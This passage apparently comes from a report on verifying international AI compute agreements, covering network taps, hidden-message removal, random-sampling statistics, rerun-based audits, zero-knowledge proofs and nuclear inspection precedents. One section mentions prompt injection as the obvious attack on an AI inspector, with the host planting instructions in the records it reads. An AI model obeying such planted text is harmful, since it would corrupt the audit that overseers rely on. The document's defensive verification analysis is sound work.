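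The states could share the control keys as well. Handing the maker's authority over system software to the verifier would only move it from one holder to another. Baker and colleagues also discuss requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through the chip, and the same rule could cover its software. Suppose the host, the verifier and a neutral agency each hold a key, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of acting in bad faith. The choice of rule then matters a great deal:

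| Signatures needed to change the software | Chance that bad-faith parties can install a rigged version | Chance that bad-faith parties can block a needed repair |
|---|---|---|
| One holder only | 10% | 10% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring two of the three signatures looks like the sensible compromise, unless the host and the neutral agency are likely to collude. Sharing the keys also answers part of Reber's objection, because an attacker who stole one key could do nothing with it alone. But a circuit on the chip counts the signatures, so key-sharing is only as reliable as the vetting and the factory observers. The same keys could also control whether a chip keeps running without a renewed licence, a much more dangerous power than reading its reports.

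The remaining option is to leave the chip as it is and collect the evidence with separate devices. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that works with existing AI hardware, could in principle use off-the-shelf components and needs no chip that both sides trust. Inspectors would have to check that the devices are wired and installed correctly, but they wouldn't have to examine the inside of the chips. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose also takes its evidence from the cables.

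## Network taps that need no shared processor

A tap on the cables handles the host's traffic, so the host will want to know what else it does with that traffic. Vetting the tap's chips would raise all the same problems as vetting AI chips. Cankaya and colleagues presented a gateway at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 that avoids this. Each side brings electronics that only it trusts, and the only parts both sides must accept are pieces of glass.

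*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper by the same lead author, draws on the experience of nuclear verification, where researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

### At the edge of the building

The gateway sits at the edge of the data centre's network, just behind the front-end machine that decrypts incoming traffic, so it handles readable data. A large data centre would probably need many gateway devices, perhaps one for every few thousand chips, because each has to keep track of the connections passing through it.

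The edge of a data centre is the easiest place to record everything because relatively little data crosses it. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* gives the example of 256 Nvidia chips serving a chatbot, which produce about 385,000 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of a word). With formatting, each token takes up about 250 bytes, so the chips send out about 0.77 gigabits a second, which a cheap network card can handle. A data centre with 200,000 chips would send out about 600 gigabits a second. The chips exchange far more data among themselves, and Cankaya thinks only random sampling is practical there.

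Recording traffic at the edge is meant to stop the results of forbidden work from leaving unrecorded, but it doesn't stop the host from doing that work inside. A secretly trained model is of little use to the host if neither the model nor its answers can get out without leaving a trace that the host must later explain.

Some data centres also encrypt their internal traffic. The gateway would then hash the encrypted data, and the host would keep the keys and hand them over with the data when the verifier asks. This fails if the keys never leave the chips' secure hardware, which may happen under some forms of Confidential Computing, because even the host couldn't then decrypt its records. The chip layer and the cable layer can therefore interfere with each other.

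### Glass that both sides can inspect

An optical splitter copies the light in one fibre into two. In the simplest kind, the manufacturer fuses the glass cores of two fibres so that some of the light crosses over. The splitter has no chip, software or power supply. The working paper calls it "inherently simple to inspect", and either side could inspect it with a microscope. For a more destructive test, a side could take the splitter to a laboratory and leave a spare in its place.

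Other passive parts, called optical isolators, let light through in only one direction. The side receiving a copy can then read the other side's messages but can't send anything back up the fibre to interfere with them.

The parties have much less to agree on with a network tap than with a chip that has 80 billion transistors. The host also doesn't need to confirm that the verifier's device has no hidden functions, as long as the host receives a copy of everything the device sends and can work out what it should have sent.

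### One packet on its way out

Suppose a customer has asked a chatbot a question, and one packet of the answer is leaving the data centre.

A packet consists of contents and a header. The header carries addresses, but also fields that the sender can fill more or less freely, and a host could hide messages in these. The packet therefore first goes through a component called an active warden, which overwrites them. The warden sets padding to zeros. Some other fields have to be unpredictable, because an outsider who could guess them might hijack the connection, so the warden fills these with random numbers from a list prepared in advance. It also keeps a table, about 200 bytes for each connection, so that it can translate the customer's replies back and the connection continues to work normally.

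The warden then holds the packet in a buffer and releases it on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry information. Cankaya and colleagues consider a buffer of 10 milliseconds, which is no longer than a chatbot typically takes to produce one token.

The verifier's device hashes the packet's contents together with those of neighbouring packets, in groups of a size both sides have agreed on. It leaves out the header, which the warden has already cleaned. The packet goes on to the customer, and the hash goes to the verifier on a separate fibre.

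The verifier's device handles readable data, and the host worries that the device might send some of it along with the hash. A splitter on the fibre gives the host a copy of everything the device sends. The host has the original data and knows the hashing rule, so it can compute the hash itself and detect even one extra bit.

The device might also hide a message in the timing of its signal or in a property of the light that an ordinary receiver ignores. To remove any such message, the host runs a re-timer that the hash passes through. The re-timer turns the light into an electrical signal and sends it out again with its own laser, on its own schedule.

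A re-timer controlled by the host could alter the hashes, so another splitter after it sends a copy back to the verifier's device, which compares the copy with what it sent. The hashes carry no timestamps, because nobody could check whether the last digits of a very precise time were genuine. Instead, each side records when each hash arrives.

| Part | What could go wrong | Who checks it, and how |
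|---|---|---|
| Active warden | Either side could hide messages in the numbers it writes | Both compare its output with the agreed random numbers |
| Hashing device, which the verifier trusts | It could send out the host's data | The host gets a copy of every hash and recomputes it |
| Re-timer, which the host runs | It could change the hashes | The verifier's device gets a copy of what leaves the re-timer |
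| Splitters | They could be something other than plain glass | Either side can inspect them or take them away |

After the last splitter, the hashes must still reach the verifier's own country, and the host could cut or drop them on the way. The working paper suggests that the hashing devices could sign a running summary of their hashes so that the verifier would notice a missing one, but it leaves this part of the design open. The host can recompute a hash but not a signature, so the sides would need a scheme such as RSA to prevent hidden messages in the signatures, known as Simmons's subliminal channel.

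### The coin flip

The warden's random numbers must come from a source that neither side controls. If the host chose them, it could use them to carry the messages the warden is there to remove. If the verifier chose them, it could use them to send the host's secrets to an accomplice watching the data centre's traffic from outside.

Cankaya and colleagues use a coin-flip protocol, in which each side supplies its own number generator:

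1. Each generator produces a list of random numbers and commits to it. It can do this by sending the other side a hash of the list with some random filler mixed in, which fixes the list without revealing it.
2. Once both commitments have arrived, both sides reveal their lists, and each checks that the other's list matches its commitment.
3. Both combine the two lists digit by digit. Where the binary digits are the same the result is 0, and where they differ it is 1.
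4. The results go into a queue, and the warden must use them strictly in order.

For example, if the host's number is 1011 and the verifier's is 0110, the result is 1101. To make the result 0000, the verifier would have had to commit to 1011, but it couldn't know the host's number before the host revealed it. As long as one side picks at random, the result is random, whatever the other side does.

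A side that disliked the result could still refuse to reveal its list after seeing the other's. But the refusal would be obvious, and because the devices prepare the numbers in bulk, the two sides would have time to deal with it before the numbers were needed for any packet. Using the numbers in order also stops anyone from picking a convenient one. Both sides know which number comes next, so each can check the warden's output.

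The same method could produce the encryption keys for internal traffic. Keys look random, so a host that could choose them freely could also hide information in them.

### What each side keeps

The verifier keeps only the hashes, so the host needs an index of what went into each one to find the right data when the verifier asks for it.

Suppose each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. One customer's answer is 120 tokens long and the next customer's is 70. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash begins with the remaining 40. If the verifier challenges the first hash, the host looks up both answers and delivers them with the questions that prompted them. The host can also publish rough labels, such as "file download" for a run of hashes, to help the verifier aim its challenges. A challenge also checks the labels, so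 the verifier doesn't have to trust them.

The number of packets covered by each hash is a compromise between the storage needed and the work of checking. For a data centre with 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues start from the most wasteful case, with one token per packet and one hash per packet. The verifier would then need 200 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) to store 6.3 quadrillion hashes a year. The host would have to store about 1,260 petabytes of data, which would cost well under 1 per cent of the price of the data centre. At the other extreme, one hash a month would take almost no storage, but checking it would mean repeating a month of work. Hashing 100 packets at a time would cut the verifier's storage to 2 petabytes.

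Hashing packets in larger groups also protects the host. A single token is easy to guess from its hash, because a model's vocabulary has only about 200,000 tokens. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could try about 5 × 10²⁰ possibilities in a month, enough to recover any plausible phrase of up to six tokens. With 100 packets in each hash, guessing becomes infeasible even if each packet carries only one token.

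If the data are missing or don't match the hash, the host fails the challenge outright. If they match, computers in the secure facility re-run the work.

### Why a few thousand checks are enough

The verifier can't re-run everything, so it picks hashes at random. The arithmetic is the same as for sampling chips from a batch. If the host has misreported a share *p* of its records, *k* checks all miss the false ones with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of finding at least one is

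1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If the host has misreported 0.1 per cent of its records, 3,200 checks will find at least one of the false records with probability 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 96 per cent. This probability is the same whether the data centre has a thousand chips or a million.

If *n* checks find no false records, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that the share of false records, *p*, is below the value at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p*, that value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The last column converts this share into a number of chips in a 200,000-chip data centre, assuming that every record took the same amount of computing.

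| Checks, all clean | False share is below (95% confidence) | Equivalent number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 60 |

The number of checks doesn't grow with the size of the data centre, but the amount of cheating that a clean result can't rule out does. In a data centre ten times as large, 0.1 per cent would be 2,000 chips. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the agreement forbids.

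A host that keeps cheating becomes more likely to be caught. If it misreports only 0.01 per cent of its records, it has a 27 per cent chance of being caught on a day with 3,200 checks. After 30 such days, its chance of having gone undetected is less than one in ten thousand.

Random checks are unlikely to catch a single violation. The working paper estimates that a 200,000-chip fleet might handle 17 billion requests a day. If one of them breaks the rules, 3,200 random checks have about a one in five million chance of including it. Random sampling therefore suits rules about the bulk of the computing, such as a ban on training, much better than rules that a host can break with one answer.

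The calculation also assumes that checks always detect false records. If they detect only half of them, the limit doubles to about 6/*n*. The verifier can sample only from what the gateway recorded.

The working paper still describes sampling as a strong deterrent, because a host that wants to stay in the agreement must avoid being caught even once. Cheating is not worthwhile when the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. One weakness is that a state can build a replica of the whole system, practise on it in secret, and then try only the attacks that worked reliably, although each attack would have to get past every layer at the same time.

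### The leak that remains

Even a complete record of the traffic leaves the host some room to hide information in the chatbot's answers. When a computer repeats an AI model's work, it may not get exactly the same result, because chips can add long lists of numbers in different orders and round them differently. If the facility's check tolerates small differences, the host can vary its answers slightly and still pass.

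Cankaya and colleagues put this at about 0.1 bits per token, compared with about 17 bits if nobody checked the answers at all. But a large data centre produces a great many tokens. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the total is

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second.

At 40 megabits a second, a one-terabyte model could leave in about 2.3 days. This is a worst case, since it assumes that every chip is busy serving customers and that the host controls every answer. Even so, it is far larger than the other leaks that the design leaves:

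| Source of the leak | Worst-case rate | Time to carry out a one-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated differences between an answer and its re-run | 40 megabits a second | 2.3 days |
| Number of packets released in each 10-millisecond window | 1.9 kilobits a second | About 130 years |
| Faked hardware failures | About 1 kilobit a day | Millions of years |

The second figure is for a simple re-timer. The order in which packets leave could carry much more information, so Cankaya and colleagues want the warden to fix both the number of packets for each connection and their order. Only the opening and closing of connections would then carry information. For failures, they suggest that the verifier look for suspicious failure rates in the records it already has.

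The working paper's main remedy for the largest leak is to require the re-run to match to the last bit, which leaves no differences to tolerate. The host would have to log the software versions it used, how it divided the work among chips, the random seeds, and which requests the chips processed together. The paper argues that the number of requests in each batch is the only one of these numerical conditions to change from moment to moment, so the extra logging is small. The facility could then repeat the work on the same kind of chip, or use a different kind and imitate the original chip's rounding in software.

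This looks achievable for chatbots. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that makes a large production model's answers exactly repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed. Imitating the rounding in software is less advanced. The lead author has demonstrated it on a small model, Qwen3 4B, with a program not yet optimised for speed. The host would also have to keep every old version of its software for as long as the verifier may issue challenges, since an update could change the rounding.

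Training is harder to cover with network taps than inference because the chips in a training run exchange huge amounts of data. The verifier would need either a monitored perimeter around the whole run or extra taps inside the building.

Exact re-runs wouldn't reduce the leak to zero. Cankaya gives a rough estimate of 100 bits a second for a well-constrained gateway, and calls the real figure the most important unknown in deciding whether taps at the edge are enough. At that rate, leaking a terabyte would take about 2,500 years, so the model itself would be safe, but leaking a 2,000-character summary would take less than three minutes. If the point of a secret computation is a short answer, such as whether a design works, the gateway can't stop it from leaking. Cankaya and colleagues accept this and say the verifier would need separate evidence of how busy the chips were, for example from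 taps inside the data centre.

The design also doesn't limit hidden messages going in, since customers can type whatever they like. The verifier's device could leak one bit to the verifier by deliberately sending a wrong hash, because the verifier would learn that an error had occurred. The working paper proposes an agreed budget for such errors, with an investigation if the device exceeds it.

### Guards, walls and power lines

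Everything so far assumes that information can leave the building only through the tapped connections. A host could bypass the taps with one unrecorded cable, or send information out by radio, through power lines, or as sound or heat. Cankaya and colleagues treat guarding the building as a separate problem.

The guarding described in the working paper would include continuous monitoring of the outer perimeter, the taps' cabling, everyone who enters and any equipment they touch. The verifier's sensors would check for suspicious radio signals and sounds, and would report nothing except an alarm. Inspectors would examine random samples of the splitters, sensors and seals.

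Completely blocking physical leaks isn't realistic, but according to the working paper, keeping them below a few kilobits a second is much more achievable. Filters on power lines and deliberate radio noise would help. Existing filters for protecting secrets are mostly assembled by hand in small numbers, so someone would have to develop a version that can be mass-produced.

The gateway therefore moves much of the burden from chip factories to guards and inspectors. This is probably a good trade, because states have far more experience watching buildings than proving that a chip has not been compromised. But guards can take bribes, and they work on the host's territory. The verifier's inspectors could also be spies, so the working paper suggests that the host could insist on teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another.

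Open questions include how to install the taps securely, how to power them, and how a device can raise an alarm that the other side can't suppress.

### Still without a hardware trial

Nobody has yet shown the complete gateway working. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link, the kind data centres use at their edge. They rely on precedents for the individual parts.

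Researchers at Rice University built a warden called NetWarden from a programmable network switch, and it kept up with 100-gigabit links. The German stock exchange uses 60 commercial taps to record and timestamp its traffic, and a German company, Infodas, makes a secure network card approved for NATO secrets. These examples are good evidence on speed and reliability but weaker evidence on trust, because each device has to satisfy only the organisation that relies on it, not a rival as well. Both the exchange's taps and the Infodas card use FPGAs, chips whose circuits the buyer can set after manufacture, which makes them harder for a factory to sabotage in advance. According to the working paper, nobody has yet built a warden wired directly into an FPGA.

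Amodo is building the closest thing to a trial, a pilot that combines network taps with re-running the work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It checks the work with DiFR, a method that tolerates small differences between the original answer and the re-run. The pilot could show whether taps and re-runs work together on real equipment, but exact re-runs and cross-checks between devices from two rival parties would need separate tests.

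A first test of the gateway could use one AI server, one FPGA gateway and one checking server, which Cankaya and colleagues think would represent a larger installation fairly well. They expect the test to take a small team of engineers a few months. They also want specialists in cybersecurity and physical security to attack the whole scheme, including the building around it.

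## Where the confidential evidence is analysed

A hash from a network tap shows that a record hasn't changed since the tap hashed it, and a power log shows how busy the chips were. Neither shows that the declared model wrote the recorded answers. If a host labels traffic as customers chatting with an approved model when a forbidden model wrote the replies, the hashes will still match, because the tap hashes whatever passes through it.

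To find this out, someone has to rerun the recorded questions on the declared model, compare the new answers with the recorded ones, and judge whether the agreement allows that kind of work. This requires the model's weights, the customers' conversations and a computer powerful enough to run the model. The host won't send its weights to a rival's laboratory, and the verifier has no reason to trust a rerun on the host's own machines.

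### The verifier's computers in the host's room

Baker and colleagues propose analysing the evidence in a "trusted cluster". The verifier supplies the chips and other equipment, guards the machines against tampering and operates them. The host controls the room around them. Its staff block any wires or radio signals that could carry data out, which may take a large Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that radio waves can't cross). They also stop the verifier's operators from leaving with storage devices and check that the screens show only what they should.

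The host's declared weights, data and code go in, and a result as short as "pass" or "fail" comes out. If the host has lied about the work, the rerun should give a different result from the declared one. A verifier that wants to steal the weights has to get them past the host's guards or hide them in the result. A host that knows which tests will run can work out part of the result itself and check the result for anything extra. But it could also prepare for those tests, so the verifier will want to keep some of them secret.

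The verifier could bribe the guards, but Baker and colleagues point out that the host already runs that risk wherever it keeps its models. The cluster doesn't have to be in the data centre it checks, so a few clusters could serve many data centres. The host would then have to transport its secrets to them.

The verifier's main difficulty is choosing chips. To repeat the host's calculations directly, it will want the same kind of chip the host used, but a company under the host's influence may have made that chip.

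### A data centre that both sides verify

Harack and colleagues propose analysing the evidence in a data centre in neutral territory, run by a neutral institution. The host does its ordinary AI work in its own data centre, which produces the hashes. Both sides inspect the hardware at both sites and then monitor it continuously. Nothing enters or leaves the neutral site unless both sides agree, and each side might also keep the right to wipe every machine there.

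The checking runs on chips with Confidential Computing. The host sends in its data, and the verifier sends in its secret tests. The chips compare the data with the earlier hashes before they run the tests, and both sides see the result. Because each side has read the other's code in advance, the verifier would struggle to slip in a program that copies weights. If one side keeps part of its code hidden, the other can still test that part without seeing it.

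The machines must then delete the host's data, and the host will want proof. Cankaya describes a method that Amodo has begun to test. The checker fills the machine's memory with incompressible random data until there is no room for anything else, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. A machine that has kept some of the host's data can't hold all the random data and will eventually give a wrong answer. Filling the working memory of a group of servers takes tens of minutes, and filling the drives takes hours. The checker also has to stop the machine from fetching the answers from a neighbouring machine, either by timing its replies or by disconnecting it.

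The plan relies on Confidential Computing, so the doubts about who made the chips also apply to it, and monitoring the finished building doesn't settle them. Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, but they acknowledge security problems that have no published robust solution. In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* described computing infrastructure that all parties trust as "a tall order".

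Harack and colleagues also concede that the plan can't by itself cover work that uses outside tools such as the internet, because the model could use them to send data out or bring data in. This is a large gap because so much AI work is now done by agents that browse the web.

### Three clusters inside the host's building

Cankaya's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* puts the analysis inside the host's own data centre, so that the host's secrets never leave the site, even in encrypted form. This "auditing environment" contains at least three small clusters, each sealed off from outside networks and built from different hardware and software. The host trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies the last. The whole environment might fit into three server racks.

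1. The verifier sends in the hashes it wants to examine, over a fibre that carries light in one direction only. The sending end has no receiver and the receiving end has no laser. The host also watches the fibre for any light coming back.
2. The host supplies the matching data, its labels for them and the settings needed to repeat the work. Glass splitters give every cluster the same input.
3. Each cluster hashes the data, rebuilds the questions and answers from the packets, and reruns the model.
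4. Each cluster checks the work against the rules, for example whether the model is on an approved list.
5. The clusters compare their results. Nothing leaves unless they all agree.
6. The result passes through equipment that removes hidden signals, and both sides get a copy. If all is well, it consists only of the hashes that the verifier asked about. If not, it can point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

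To pass a false record, the host would have to fool a cluster that the verifier built. If the verifier programmed its cluster to send out stolen weights, the output wouldn't match the others and would be blocked. The cluster could still leak one bit by deliberately blocking a result, as a tap could by sending a wrong hash, so this design also needs an agreed limit on faults.

The protection depends on the clusters having different weaknesses. If all three used the same software library, the host might find one malicious file that took over all of them.

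| | Trusted cluster (Baker and colleagues) | Mutually verified data centre (Harack and colleagues) | Auditing environment (Cankaya) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the computers | Verifier | Both sides, jointly | Host, verifier and a third party, one cluster each |
| Who guards them | Verifier guards the machines, host guards the room | Both sides, on neutral ground | Both sides, in the host's building |
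| What goes in | Host's weights, data and code | Host's encrypted data and verifier's secret tests | Hashes from the verifier, matching data from the host |
| What comes out | Pass or fail, or a little more | Test results, to both sides | The hashes in question, to both sides |
| What exposes a dishonest host | The rerun gives a different answer | The data don't match the hashes, or fail the tests | The verifier's cluster finds a mismatch |
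| What exposes a dishonest verifier | Unexpected data leaving the room | Review of its code before it runs | Its output differs from that of the other clusters |

Cankaya's design needs the least agreement about hardware, but its secrecy requirement is strict. A slow leak may be tolerable at the gateway. In the auditing environment, however, programmable machines that the verifier controls handle the host's weights and its customers' data, and Cankaya thinks even a few leaked bits could matter. Three racks are easier to guard than a whole data centre, but a host with fifty data centres might need fifty such rooms. Sharing one room would mean moving the secrets between sites.

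### Judging what the work was for

Some rules need no judgement, so a program can check them exactly, such as a rule that a model must be on an approved list. It is harder to settle with a fixed test whether a long conversation amounts to help with a banned weapon.

An AI inspector could read the record instead. Cankaya reports that Hausenloy and Li built one on Anthropic's Claude that returns a verdict, a confidence level and the signals behind it. In their demonstration, it distinguished training from ordinary use by readings such as power and temperature. The Agentic Witnessing protocol limits the AI auditor to four replies (true, false, unsure or error), which leaves it little room to leak what it has read. The obvious attack is prompt injection, in which the host plants instructions to the inspector in the text it reads.

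Human inspectors are harder to trick in this way, but nobody can wipe their memories. Harack and colleagues would use them only for cases that software can't resolve. The two sides would agree on what an inspector may see, and the inspector would send out one bit for each judgement, perhaps by raising a flag visible from outside. Afterwards, the inspector might have to avoid government and AI company jobs for some years. The most extreme version would isolate inspectors for years, which Harack and colleagues think is unworkable in most cases.

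As long as the host keeps the data, inspectors can also reanalyse old records with better software, so a host that cheats today has to guess what future tests will detect.

### A small device that gives the orders

The clusters have to be fast enough to run a large model and simple enough for their owners to trust, and no single machine meets both requirements, so Cankaya splits each cluster in two. The "executor" is a fast commercial AI machine that nobody needs to trust. The "instructor" is a small device with very little logic, perhaps a custom FPGA, built by the party that relies on it.

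Suppose the host claims that a model, given a question, produced certain internal numbers and the answer "Paris". The instructor sends the executor the model and the question but withholds the numbers and the answer. The executor does the calculation and returns its result, which the instructor compares with the claim. An executor secretly working for the host couldn't just repeat a false claim, because it was never given the claim. The comparison is simple enough for a tiny device to do.

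The instructor can also refuse any program not signed by both sides. TrustGuard is a partial precedent. In this research design, a small "sentry" rechecks an untrusted processor's arithmetic before letting any output through. Its logic took only 3,543 lines of hardware code.

But the host supplies the question and the model, and it could hide the false answer in either for a rigged executor to find. Baker and colleagues suggest having the host convert its code so that it also runs on the verifier's own kind of chip, which would help because a trick built into one company's chips wouldn't work on another's. The comparison between clusters also helps, as long as their executors come from different makers.

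### Getting the same answer twice

All this works best if a rerun gives exactly the same result as the original, but adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. For example, suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds the total to 1,000, and it does the same after adding the second 4, so it ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010.

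Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to exact reruns of inference (running a finished model) and a remedy for each:

| Why a rerun may differ | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The software picks words partly at random | Record the random seeds |
| In some models, the other requests in the batch affect which part of the model handles a question | Rerun the whole batch |
| The order of additions changes the rounding | Use whole-number arithmetic, or fix the order |
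| Numbers too large for their format get cut off at the maximum | Let them wrap around instead, as a clock does |
| Host and verifier round divisions differently | Agree on one rule |
| Hardware errors | Repeat the calculation |

Whole-number arithmetic is the simplest cure for the rounding problem, but it means converting the model, and hosts may not want to.

Cankaya argues that hosts needn't change their arithmetic if they record enough about how they did it, and regards the remaining work as engineering. His demonstration imitates the rounding in software, but only for a small model. The Verde system gets identical results from several different Nvidia chips by fixing the order of operations and using 32-bit numbers, which are larger than the 8-bit and 16-bit formats AI chips are built for. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) include reproducible reruns among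 the existing ways to check an AI service, and note that the method needs only one honest party among those doing the rerun.

One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating another chip in software takes around 10,000 times as much computing as running the chip, which would be practical only at very small scales. Random checks are done at such a scale. If 200,000 chips handle 17 billion requests a day, each request takes about one chip-second. Rerunning 3,200 of them a day with 10,000 times the computing would keep fewer than 400 chips busy, about 0.2 per cent of the fleet.

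### Why training is harder

To check a training run, the verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model, and repeats the work between them. If a run uses 20,000 chips and saves a checkpoint every hour, a checking cluster with 100 similar chips would need at least 200 hours to repeat one interval. The repeat also has to match the original order of additions across all the chips in the run. This is possible, since Google trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure, but its own TPU chips have long been deterministic. Nvidia-style chips often run faster when the order isn't fixed.

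A host can also invent a training history that survives a rerun. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to do this, such as joining parts of two different runs and presenting them as one. The only evidence would be at the join, and if the record has 10,000 intervals, rerunning 100 at random has a 1 per cent chance of including it. The verifier therefore needs a test that takes little enough compute to apply to every interval, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

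The host might also submit "training" code that does no training and simply copies finished weights out of the data. A rerun would reproduce this perfectly. The defence is to accept only code with the structure of real training:

*W*ᵢ₊₁ = *W*ᵢ + *u*(*g*₁, …, *g*ᵢ)

Here *W*ᵢ is the set of weights at step *i*, and *gᵢ* is the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error on the current data. The rule *u*, which turns gradients into weight changes, has to be short, and the verifier can replace the host's gradient calculation with its own. A host could then insert prepared weights only by disguising them as the result of ordinary learning.

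Choosing the starting weights and data order at random, in a way the verifier can confirm, defeats many other forgeries. This doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own training data as it goes, because there is no fixed dataset to shuffle. Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments, and nobody has proved that the list of attacks is complete.

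### Proofs instead of a room

A zero-knowledge proof could make the room unnecessary. It convinces the verifier that a calculation was done correctly and reveals nothing else about the secret inputs. The host would keep its weights and data, generate the proof on its own machines and hand over a short file, which the verifier could check in seconds. None of the verifier's devices would touch the host's secrets. Cankaya treats such proofs as a plan B, to adopt if they come to require little enough computation.

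To make a proof, the host writes the calculation as equations over whole numbers and commits to every intermediate value, so it can't change them later. It then answers random challenges, which it would almost certainly fail if any equation were false. One standard technique checks a sum of about a million terms in 20 short rounds, and most of a language model's work consists of such sums.

The host does pay heavily for this. AI chips are built for small numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. Proving one small fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. Xia and colleagues collected reported costs, which come from different machines and security settings and so allow only rough comparison:

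| What the proof covers | Reported time |
|---|---|
| One pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens | Just over 13 minutes on one Nvidia A100 |
| Whole answers from two models of under 300 million parameters | 86 to 174 tokens a minute |
| Answers from the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 (the company Attestable) | 53 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 |
| One fine-tuning step on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself |

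These figures are less discouraging if only a random sample of passes has to be proved. Even at the A100's speed, 28 chips running continuously could prove 3,000 passes a day, enough to show that fewer than about 0.1 per cent of the day's records are false. The leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters, but in the system behind the A100 figure, proving time grows only with about the square root of the model's size. On that trend, proving as many passes of a trillion-parameter model would take roughly 250 chips. A model that large wouldn't fit on one chip, so this assumes that each proof could be split among several.

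Besides being slow, proofs work on whole numbers, so most systems prove a converted copy of the model, whose answers may differ slightly from the recorded ones. Cankaya calls reproducing the original rounding inside a proof an open problem. The calculation being proved is also normally public, so the host would have to reveal its model's structure, though not its weights, and the verifier couldn't easily keep its tests secret.

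Proofs of training are further off. Ansari places them among the mechanisms that are most needed for treaties but least developed. Xia and colleagues describe an audit that takes less computation, which proves that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chose. The computation required doesn't grow with the length of the training run, but the audit wouldn't reveal what data the host had trained the model on.

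## What the host can switch off

Signatures, hashes and reruns let the verifier check whether the evidence it receives is genuine, but they don't help if the host stops the evidence from arriving. A verifier can design, own and seal a camera whose signed images would be very hard to forge. But the camera still runs on the host's electricity, stands in the host's locked room and sends its images over the host's network, so anyone who cuts a cable can stop the images. The inspectors who service the camera also need visas from the host.

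If the host switches off the monitoring, inspectors lose continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of what happened to monitored items between visits. With that record, an inspector who counted a store of uranium last year can check the seals instead of counting again. After a gap, the inspector has to remeasure everything. Remeasuring can account for a stock that stayed in place, but inspectors can't go back and watch a workshop that made centrifuge parts during the gap.

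### North Korea, 2002 and 2009

In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants at Yongbyon, and the IAEA monitored the freeze with seals and cameras. In December 2002 North Korea announced that it would restart the plants and asked the agency to remove the equipment. If it did not, North Korea would "take necessary measures unilaterally", according to the IAEA's (2002) report to its Board. The director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, replied that this would violate North Korea's safeguards agreement (its inspection agreement with the IAEA) and proposed an urgent meeting of technical experts.

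North Korea cut most of the seals at the reactor and obstructed the cameras on 21 December, the IAEA (2002) announced. According to a second IAEA (2002) statement, it did the same at two more plants on 23 and 24 December, including the one that separates plutonium from used fuel. Yousry Abushady, who was responsible for the inspections, told the IAEA that the North Koreans covered the cameras and pointed them at the wall. On 27 December North Korea ordered the inspectors out. Its official reason was that the freeze had ended and the inspectors were no longer needed (Dawn, *N.Korea to expel UN nuclear inspectors*, 2002).

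This explained why the freeze monitoring had ended, but North Korea's safeguards agreement under the NPT required inspections with or without a freeze. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT. The IAEA's Board reported the matter to the UN Security Council the next month, but the Council imposed nuclear sanctions only after North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006.

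Inspectors returned in 2007 under a new deal that lasted less than two years. The Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch in April 2009, and North Korea ended all cooperation with the IAEA in protest. The inspectors received notice on 14 April, removed their seals and switched off their cameras on 15 April, and left the next day, according to the IAEA (2009).

Once the seals were off, nobody outside North Korea could follow the fuel, so there is still no reliable figure for the country's plutonium. In April 2026, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, could only estimate "a few dozen warheads" (Euronews, 2026). Seismic stations abroad still pick up North Korea's tests, and satellites show when the reactor is running. ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026) describes how the agency identified a new enrichment plant at Yongbyon that August by comparing satellite images with photographs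 of a visit by Kim Jong Un, which showed centrifuges on both floors. The agency could see inside the building only because North Korea had published the photographs.

### Iran's sealed recordings

Under its 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted much more monitoring than its ordinary safeguards agreement required. The United States left the deal in 2018, and on 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the extra measures altogether. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) describes a compromise in which the cameras kept running, the agency serviced them every three months, and the recordings stayed in Iran under IAEA seals. If Iran returned to the deal, the agency could use the recordings to fill the gap in its monitoring.

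Iran withheld the footage to press the other parties to restore the deal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022).

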